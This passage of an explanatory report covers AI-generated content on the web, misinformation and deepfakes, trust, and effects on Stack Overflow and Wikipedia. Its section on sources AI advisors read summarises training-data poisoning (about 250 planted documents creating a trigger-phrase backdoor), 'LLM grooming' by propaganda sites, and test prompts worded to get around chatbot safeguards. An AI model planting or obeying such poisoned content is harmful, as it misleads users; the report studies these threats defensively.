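| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
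| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The first two teams used the same archive, Common Crawl, and the same main detector, yet one estimate for English pages is three times the other. Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate by running the detector on pages from before 2022, when AI wrote almost nothing on the web. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages. It also caught 72 percent of the texts in a standard collection of AI-written English. They corrected for both kinds of error and used a second detector on English pages.

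Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged, without a correction. If their detector raised false alarms on 1 percent of human pages and caught 72 percent of AI pages, the true share would be

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.72 - 0.01} \approx 0.13.$$

So the correction alone explains little of the gap, and more of it probably comes from the cut-off for flagging a page as AI-generated. Bestvater and colleagues seem to have used a stricter cut-off, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text. For now, AI's share of English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third. Estimates for other languages are even less reliable, because the detector caught only 36 percent of AI text in a multilingual test.

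The 35 percent figure for dated pages also calls for caution, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the study.

The studies also disagree about the trend. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 pages and found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. If that held for all new pages, growth in AI's share of the whole web should slow as the share approached half. Visokay and colleagues found that this growth was speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Graphite counted only articles, so the recent growth may be on other pages, such as those of shops and small firms. Europol, the European police agency, estimated in 2022 that AI's share of all online content would reach 90 percent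 by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The share is well below that on any of these measures.

### Music, posts and videos

The French streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On its busiest days in June 2026, such tracks made up more than half of all uploads, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. At Apple Music the share is over a third, according to *Sick of AI slop?*, Tsu's August 2026 report in the New York Times.

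The main figures for social media posts come from Pangram, which sells AI detectors. It found signs of AI in nearly half of X posts longer than 50 words. Fortune (2026) reported that Pangram flagged over 40 percent of long LinkedIn posts as entirely AI-written. Both figures leave out short posts, which detectors can't judge reliably.

Evidence on video is more limited. In a 2025 experiment by Kapwing, a company that sells an AI-powered video editor, low-quality AI videos made up more than 20 percent of the first short videos that YouTube showed a new user. A new user has no viewing history to guide YouTube's recommendations, so established users may see a different share.

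Platforms have started removing some synthetic content. Tsu reports that Spotify removed 75 million tracks in 2025, though these included duplicates and bulk uploads as well as AI music. TikTok removed more than 377,000 videos in the first three months of 2026 for breaking its rules on AI. Deezer now deletes AI tracks that nobody has played for six months and those whose uploaders use fake plays to collect royalties. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer has also kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and promised that, by the end of 2026, users will have a switch to hide AI music from their searches.

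Platforms in the European Union also report their moderation decisions to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted 153 million reports about synthetic media between September 2023 and April 2026. Most were about removing content or showing it to fewer people, and only about 1 in 100 were about labeling it. These totals don't measure how much synthetic media the platforms missed.

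### How much of it people see

AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays on Deezer, and as many as 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. At that rate of fraud, genuine listening to AI music would be at most half a percent of all plays. Yet 57 percent of users have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, by Deezer's own count, while 74 percent of streaming users surveyed think they have none (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

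Popular parts of the web also contain less AI text than obscure ones. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6 percent of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the bottom group. Over the whole study period, the top group held about 4 percent of pages, but someone clicking links at random would have spent 30 percent of their time there. Government and university sites had AI text on about 6 percent of pages. Graphite found that most AI-written articles don't appear in Google results or ChatGPT answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*.

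A household can therefore avoid much AI text by starting from well-known sites. This helps less with local questions. Residents looking for news about the well might turn to the sites of small businesses, clubs and local organisations. Most of those sites have few links, and sites with few links account for almost four fifths of the growth in AI text.

Much of this material is accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false statements were more common in months when more new web text came from AI. They found no significant link, although most Americans they surveyed believed there was one. With about three dozen monthly samples, the test could detect only a fairly strong correlation. The study also found that AI-written pages resemble one another more than human-written pages do and have a more positive tone.

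Research from before ChatGPT suggests that outright fabrication is a small part of what people consume. In 2020 Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that news of all kinds made up at most 14 percent of Americans' media consumption, and fake news sites 0.15 percent. Their estimate leaves out false claims in ordinary outlets and in conversation.

### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued against fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

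They argued that false stories were already plentiful and that few people read them. Doubling the number of false stories doesn't make a reader with half an hour for news spend longer on them. Misinformation is limited by demand, which comes mostly from a small group of people who already distrust mainstream sources. Making false content more polished with AI adds little, because forgers could already edit photographs or put false captions on real ones, and honest publishers can use the same tools. Tailored messages still have to reach their targets, and earlier research had found little benefit from tailoring. The persuasion experiments described above later supported that finding.

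Ceren Budak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about misinformation in general in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). On average, people see little false or inflammatory content, and exposure is concentrated in a fringe of people who look for it. Nir Grinberg and colleagues earlier found that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election.

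Real footage can also mislead without AI. In the opinion piece *The greatest threat to truth isn't AI or fake news*, communications adviser Mendelsohn (2026) describes a 15-second clip from a friendly 23-minute interview that led viewers to think the interviewer had been hostile or the guest incompetent. He considers such clips a bigger danger than AI content, although AI now finds and cuts them much faster.

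The sceptics are probably right about national politics, where voters have many other sources and firm opinions. But low average exposure can hide serious harm. Budak and colleagues want platforms to concentrate on the few people who see the most false content. The argument about demand also assumes that people see false content only if they choose it, but someone who asks an AI assistant an ordinary question may get a false answer. In a small town, a forged document may do harm with only a few readers if their neighbours trust their opinions.

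### Elections and influence campaigns

Elections since 2023 have mostly gone as the sceptics expected. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Many of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In the American midterms of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so synthetic content is unlikely to have decided who controls Congress, though it could have mattered in a close local race.

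The campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 fit the sceptics' view less well. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. But the operators also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

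The mass posting of comments failed, as the sceptics would predict. The operators did better when they relied on the credibility of real outlets and real people, which gave them an audience they couldn't have reached through volume. OpenAI can only report the campaigns it catches, and those may be less skilful than the rest. Its account also doesn't establish whether anyone changed their mind.

Some publishers also make money from the reputations of publications they buy. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into an Australian-run company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, and later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". To avoid being misled this way, a household that relies on a trusted local newspaper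 would have to notice when its owner changed.

### Trust in news and in AI answers

Surveys show no general collapse in trust since ChatGPT appeared. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 40 percent said they trusted most news most of the time. That figure was the same in 2023 and 2024, but four points higher at the height of the pandemic. However, 58 percent of the 2025 respondents worried about telling true from false online. The institute's 2026 report, as Mendelsohn cites it, found that people watch about three quarters of online news video on platforms other than the publishers' own, so they often see a clip apart from the outlet that can vouch for it.

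Trust has fallen further in the United States. Pew found that 76 percent of adults had at least some trust in national news organisations in 2016, 67 percent in March 2025, and 56 percent that autumn. The latest drop was too sudden to match the steady growth of AI text, so politics or other events may explain more of it.

People trust AI answers cautiously. In Pew's August 2025 survey of 5,153 American adults, 53 percent of those who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6 percent had a lot. About one in ten adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes.

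Surveys like these can't isolate AI's effect, because there is no otherwise similar country without AI to compare with. A fall in trust is harmful when people stop believing sources that remain reliable, but if unreliable material becomes more common, they should trust unfamiliar sources less.

Experiments can test whether synthetic content affects trust, but usually only over a short period. The quiz at *Süddeutsche Zeitung* lowered trust slightly even in that newspaper. In an earlier experiment with 2,005 people in Britain, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) found that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more people uncertain than deceived. Those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

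Case reports describe real events in detail, but reporters tend to choose striking ones. For example, two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody knows how it would have done without the recording.

Suspicion can also hurt people who may have done nothing wrong. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI. Some writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, complain that its new detector has mislabelled their work.

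### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes are common, someone can more easily dismiss a genuine recording or report as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". In 2023, for example, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's self-driving software might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

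The dividend follows from ordinary probability. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the waterworks manager covered up the arsenic, and that a genuine video would surface 10 percent of the time if he did. If the chance that someone would forge such a video is 0.1 percent, whether or not the manager is guilty, seeing a video raises the resident's estimate of a cover-up to 96 percent. If the chance of a forgery is 5 percent, the estimate rises only to 42 percent.

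The manager's denial adds no evidence, because a manager would call the video fake whether guilty or innocent. The resident's belief that fakes are common helps a guilty manager. Forgers who never target the town can create that belief, and so can news stories that exaggerate how much of the web is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories about themselves misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Some of the false claims suggested that nobody could know what was true anymore, and others blamed opponents and rallied supporters. When participants read about the scandal, both kinds of claim raised support for the politician, and they worked better than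 an apology or silence. When participants saw video of the scandal, the claims mostly failed to raise support. The claims didn't reduce general trust in the media in either case.

These results suggest that the town's waterworks could dismiss the laboratory report more easily than a video. But the experiments ended before convincing AI video became cheap to make. In more recent tests, viewers called genuine videos fake about as often as they called the best synthetic ones fake. Video may therefore now give weaker protection against dismissal, though someone would have to repeat the experiments to find out.

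### Whether recordings keep testimony honest

The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support testimony in two ways. They can settle disputes about what happened, such as what someone said at a council meeting. They also make people more careful to tell the truth, because someone may have recorded the event they are describing. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop, and fears that deepfakes will remove it.

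Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. A video carries information about an event if it is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't. In the example of the manager, when forgeries were rare, a video was about 100 times as likely to exist if there was a cover-up as if there wasn't. When forgeries were common, it was only about 3 times as likely. Even a genuine video therefore carries less information when forgeries are common. On this account, deepfakes can do harm without fooling anyone, because they also stop people from learning things that are true.

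Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks such warnings exaggerate. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he points out that people have faked photographs almost since photography began. He argues that people could rely on recordings because photographers, editors and others followed rules and punished those who broke them, not simply because a machine made the recordings. On his view, deepfakes are mainly a social problem, and societies can adapt their rules as they have before.

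Habgood-Coote seems right that trust in recordings depends on social practices, but the whole community shares those practices. Even if one household's advisor could authenticate every video, officials would still know that most residents couldn't. If Rini is right about why people speak carefully, those officials would have less reason to tell the truth, and the advisor would have less reliable testimony to work with.

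## False and synthetic material in the sources AI advisors read

An AI advisor can pick up a falsehood from a page it retrieves while answering a question or from the pages its model was trained on. Researchers have tested both routes in real advisors.

### Search results full of AI text

When ChatGPT searches the web, AI has often written or helped to write the pages it cites. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran a detector on the pages ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. It flagged 38.9 percent of them in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. These shares are higher than most estimates for the whole web, probably because most of the questions asked for the best of something, such as restaurants or video streamers. Marketers write many pages to get their products into such answers. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, the January figure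 was 20.6 percent. (Druck and Smith themselves work for Graphite, a marketing firm.)

Search ranking can further increase the share of AI-written pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added AI-written pages one at a time. When two thirds of the pages were AI-written, so were about 80 percent of the top ten results, both with a simple ranker that matches keywords and with one that uses a language model. Yet the answers stayed about as accurate as before, at 68 to 70 percent.

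Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy", but it was reasonable to rank the AI-written pages higher. AI had written them by combining the originals, and an AI judge rated 67 percent of them correct, compared with 52 percent of the originals. The problem is that twenty pages summarising the same ten originals add no independent evidence. If one original gives the wrong legal limit for arsenic, several pages may repeat the error and seem to confirm each other.

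The experiment also included pages that AI had written to mislead. The language-model ranker kept almost all of them out of the top ten. The keyword ranker gave them up to 24 percent of the places, but the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This is good evidence that an advisor can filter what it retrieves, although a skilled attacker would have tried harder to get past the rankers.

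Druck and Smith studied what happens when a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. In their most realistic simulation, they asked a question ten times, turned one answer into an article, added it to the pool of pages, and repeated this for up to 30 rounds. For questions about the best of something, all ten answers named the same items 2 percent of the time at the start and 77 percent at the end. The items that survived did so largely by chance. In a faster version of the simulation, every answer about the best video games at first included *Half-Life*, and later none did. The model also cited its own articles more often than their number or quality could explain.

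The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because it adds an article on the same question in every round while nobody else publishes anything. But it shows a weakness in cross-checking. Ten pages that agree might reassure the household, even though all ten come from a single answer.

### Propaganda meant for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish large numbers of pro-Russian stories, though few people seem to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers suspect that the network's operators are writing for AI systems, hoping that the stories will end up in training data or search results. They call this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

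In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder, 33.5 percent of the answers repeated the story, 48.2 percent debunked it, and the rest were inconclusive.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question in two countries, for 416 answers in total. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and about two thirds of those came from Gemini. Eight percent linked to Pravda sites, almost entirely in answers about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little, more than deliberate grooming.

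NewsGuard's use of obscure questions can't explain most of the gap between 33 and 5 percent, because ten of the second study's 13 questions were also about narrow claims, and five of those ten came from NewsGuard. The counting rules and the choice of chatbots probably matter more. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation, and that it worded questions to get around safeguards. NewsGuard also tested several smaller chatbots. But the second study's 13 questions, asked on a single day, are too few to establish a reliable rate.

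NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims from the news in general. The share of answers that repeated the claims rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Chatbots began searching the web over the same year, and The Decoder reports that their refusal rate fell from 31 percent to zero. The share of claims they debunked must therefore also have risen, from about 51 to 65 percent. By January 2026 the repetition rate had fallen to just over 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

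These tests don't show whether people would do better without AI. With NewsGuard's help, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared AI with ordinary search engines on 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. It asked about each story neutrally and then as if it were true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and they failed completely less often than the search engines did. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

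AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a think tank's finding that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts. This figure doesn't measure how often chatbots present propaganda as fact, because an answer can cite a state outlet to report or rebut a government's claims. The same caution applies to the Reporters Without Borders finding in Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

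It hardly matters to the household whether a data void is accidental. Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit one by repeating a story across many fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. A town's well is an obvious target because few people outside the town write about it, so a forger with a few dozen web pages could supply most of what a search finds. Breaking news has the same problem for a few hours or days. According to NewsGuard (2025), false claims about current events often spread before reliable reports in June 2025, and chatbots failed to debunk them 40 percent of the time.

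NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. A careful public article about the well could therefore fill the void and help every advisor in town.

### Planted documents in training data

Turning off web search would keep the forgers' pages out of an advisor's answers, but the advisor would still depend on what its model learned in training. A small number of planted documents can affect that learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues planted documents in training data that taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for models of every size they tested, although the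 largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Adding clean text therefore does little to counter the poisoning, but filtering does more. If a developer's filter removes 90 percent of planted documents, an attacker has to get about 2,500 into the raw data for 250 to remain.

Learning to produce gibberish on cue is much simpler than learning a false claim, so this experiment can't show that 250 documents would change a model's answers about arsenic. A 2025 experiment by Daniel Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* comes closer. They replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in its answers increased by 4.8 percent. Their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a household that chose its advisor by test scores would have had no warning.

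Alber and colleagues also found a partial defence. They checked the medical claims in each answer against a database of established medical relationships, and this caught about 92 percent of the harmful passages. A group could do this privately with any model, if someone has built a good database for the subject.

### Model collapse

AI-generated text might also damage later models even without a deliberate attack. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. Within several generations, the text had lost much of its variety and some of it was nonsense, an effect they called model collapse.

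Druck and Smith use a die to explain how rare facts can disappear from models. In ten rolls, there is a 16 percent chance that no 2 comes up. If that happens, someone who makes a new die to match those rolls will leave out the 2, and no later die made the same way can bring it back.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse depends on throwing away the old data. On the real web, new pages mostly join the old ones. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical method, trained repeatedly on its own output. If $E_1$ is the first model's squared error, the error after $n$ generations is

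$$E_n = n\,E_1$$

when each generation's data replaces the last, but

$$E_n = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,E_1$$

when all the data accumulates. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. New mistakes matter less and less because they make up a shrinking part of the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with small models of text, images and molecules.

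As of 2026, a general collapse looks unlikely. Models have improved greatly even as AI's share of the web has grown. Developers can keep their old data, filter new pages, and train on synthetic text that software has checked. Damage to rare material is harder to rule out. Noroozian and colleagues point out that small communities, such as editors of minority-language encyclopedias, have very little time to check plausible AI text.

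### How often news answers are wrong

Audits of ordinary news questions measure the combined effect of bad sources and the advisor's own mistakes. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that free AI assistants had given in May and June 2025. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31 percent of answers, with accuracy in 20 percent and with missing context in 14 percent.

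| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates this result. An answer could count toward the 45 percent for lacking a proper source, even if everything in it was true. Leaving sourcing aside, the assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

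The assistants were already improving. In the BBC's part of the audit, 37 percent of answers had a significant problem, down from 51 percent in an earlier round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 percent figure, which describes models from more than a year earlier.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested newer models in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90 percent right, and Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6 percent. Accuracy across the group fell by about 16 points when the chatbots had no answers to choose from. More than 70 percent of the errors occurred because the chatbot found no relevant page, or found one that gave different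 details. When a chatbot had the right page, it nearly always answered correctly.

Audits that ask chatbots open questions about civic topics have had mixed results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims Full Fact was testing for, but some gave outdated figures or presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

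### How far a private library could go

A group could try to avoid polluted sources by having its advisor read only a private library of trusted documents. A less restrictive option is to let the advisor search the web but rank sources strictly. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources assistants cite are already highly credible. Perplexity cited fewer sources than OpenAI's models, and a larger share of its sources were highly credible. OpenAI's models covered more topics but drew on unreliable pages more often.

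Strict limits on which sources an AI advisor reads can exclude useful corrections. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories whose only correction was in Turkish. A chatbot searching the open web found it, but few private libraries would have included it.

A private library could work very well for questions whose answers change slowly. From toxicology textbooks, medical guidelines and past court decisions, the household could learn what arsenic does to the body and who is liable for it. The library could also include web pages saved before 2022, which contain almost no AI text. Many groups could share the cost, but they would still have to check what they add. Even Wikipedia's editors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*.

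The model that reads the library is harder to replace, since few groups can afford to train a good one from scratch. The rest would have to rely on a developer's filtering and use the library to check the model's answers.

Current events are the main gap. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, chatbots' accuracy on the day's news fell from between 89 and 97 percent to between 51 and 61 percent, where random guessing would have scored 20 percent. A library that receives no new documents would presumably do little better. Subscriptions to good newspapers would close much of the gap for national news. They would help less with the town's own news, because even chatbots that could search the whole web often failed on very local details.

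Disputed facts also require material from outside the library. If the library leaves out the second water document, the advisor can't compare it with the first or trace its origin. The household may also ask a question with a false premise, such as why the laboratory mishandled its samples when it had handled them properly. In the same study, subtle false premises cut the chatbots' accuracy to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time. To correct the household's question, the advisor would need evidence of how the laboratory had handled the samples.

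Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots drew on substantially different websites for the same news, so agreement between several advisors can be some evidence that they are right. For a question about the well, though, every advisor would probably find the same few pages. The waterworks' sampling records would be the most useful addition to the household's library, if the waterworks publishes them.

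## Whether people and publishers keep supplying public knowledge

Advisors depend on other people to publish nearly everything they read, including the waterworks' sampling records. Volunteers answer strangers' questions and edit encyclopedias, and news companies pay reporters partly with what they earn from visitors. The earlier formal models predict that AI answers will reduce both kinds of work, and several years of records are now available to check those predictions.

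### Questions on Stack Overflow

Programmers have asked and answered each other's questions in public on Stack Overflow since 2008. Weekly posts were already falling before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they fell to about 40,000, a drop that would have taken almost three years at the earlier pace.

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older trend. Two of the sites serve programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. Relative to these sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent over the six months,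 and by about 25 percent towards the end. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20 percent within 15 weeks.

Something else that winter, such as the layoffs at American technology firms, might have reduced posting by English-speaking programmers, but layoffs should have reduced posting on other forums too, and *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch and colleagues found no effect on Reddit. Layoffs also wouldn't explain why posts fell most for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training material. The comparison may understate ChatGPT's effect, because some people in Russia and China get around the restrictions.

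The share of Stack Overflow posts that readers voted down hardly changed, so the site didn't lose only its worst posts. Relative to the comparison sites, first-time users posted about 8 percent less, users with 1 to 100 earlier posts about 22 percent less, and those with more than 100 about 15 percent less. Experienced users cut back mostly on answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people visit.

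### Whether the lost questions matter

AI may have taken over questions that the archive had already answered. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, using an AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Almost all of the loss of basic questions was in popular topics, on which Stack Overflow already had plenty of material.

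These figures are shares, though, so the number of advanced questions could have fallen even as their share rose. Given the figures above, it would have fallen if total questions dropped by more than about 72 percent. Weekly posts of all kinds had already halved between May 2022 and May 2024, and Han and colleagues' data run for another year and a half. The lost questions were not mostly repeats, since duplicates made up only about 3 percent of posts.

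Still, people seem to keep asking in public the questions AI can't yet answer. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, a rare topic before ChatGPT, grew almost 19-fold. If the town followed the same pattern, residents would move their questions about what arsenic does to the body to private chats but keep asking about this particular well on the neighbourhood forum. That would be a fairly good outcome, although the forum would keep losing questions as AI improved.

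Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may also have moved their discussions elsewhere. If so, they don't seem to have moved them to GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. *Coding Alone?* followed the same developers over time and found that the link between their output and their participation in public reviews and comments had weakened. Contacts across projects declined less than the rest.

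Some of the missing discussion takes place with chatbots. The company that runs the chatbot can learn from those conversations, but the public and rival companies can't read them. The household's advisor could therefore keep improving at programming after the public archive had stopped growing, but the new knowledge would belong to the company.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human views of Wikipedia pages had fallen about 8 percent from the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation calculated this figure after discovering that an apparent surge in human visitors around May came from disguised bots, as Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains. The foundation blames the decline on AI answers and social media. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline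 in Human Visitors* reports its warning that fewer visits may eventually mean fewer volunteers and donors.

In Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board doubts that AI is the main cause. The former chair argues that younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching for articles, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". New registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 percent. These figures compare only two years, so they can't show how much of either change came after ChatGPT's release.

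In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had the model behind the early ChatGPT write its own version of 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia articles, then split the articles by how closely its version resembled the real one. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate most closely should have lost the most readers. Among articles less than six months old, the closely imitated ones lost about 29,000 monthly views each relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but that difference could be due to chance.

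Views of the imitable articles stayed about level while views of the other articles rose, which produced the relative loss. A run of big news stories missing from the model's training data could have caused the same pattern without AI taking any readers away. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared language editions instead. The number of editors changed significantly in only five, and ChatGPT wasn't available in three of those languages.

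Wikipedia has lost readers, but nobody has clearly shown that it has lost editors because of AI. This makes sense if most readers want a quick fact and most editors write for other reasons. Editors may also react more slowly than readers, as Lyu and colleagues suggest.

### Visits lost to AI summaries

Wikipedia is unusually exposed to changes at Google, which has historically sent it nearly 90 percent of its visitors, according to the Wikimedia Foundation. In May 2024 Google began showing AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States, but it didn't do so by default in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles and their German or French versions. After the US launch,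 visits to the English versions fell by 5.5 percent relative to the German ones and 4.8 percent relative to the French ones. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Search visits to German articles, which had no AI summaries, fell more than half as much as visits to English articles. The average English article got 16 percent fewer visits in the eight months after the launch than in the five months before, and the average German article got 11 percent fewer. Seasonal changes probably explain some of this shared fall, since the earlier months ran from December to April.

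The estimate isn't very robust. The effect might be zero if English and German traffic would have drifted apart after May 2024 anyway, by more than about 40 percent of the largest drift before the launch. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google also disputes how the study counts visits. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a larger estimate of about 15 percent, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

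A 5 percent overall loss could mean a large loss on the searches that showed a summary. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If only American readers saw summaries, and saw them on a third of their searches, those searches would have to send 39 percent fewer visits to produce the overall loss. This is close to the 40 percent drop in clicks in the field experiment that Liu and Zhu cite.

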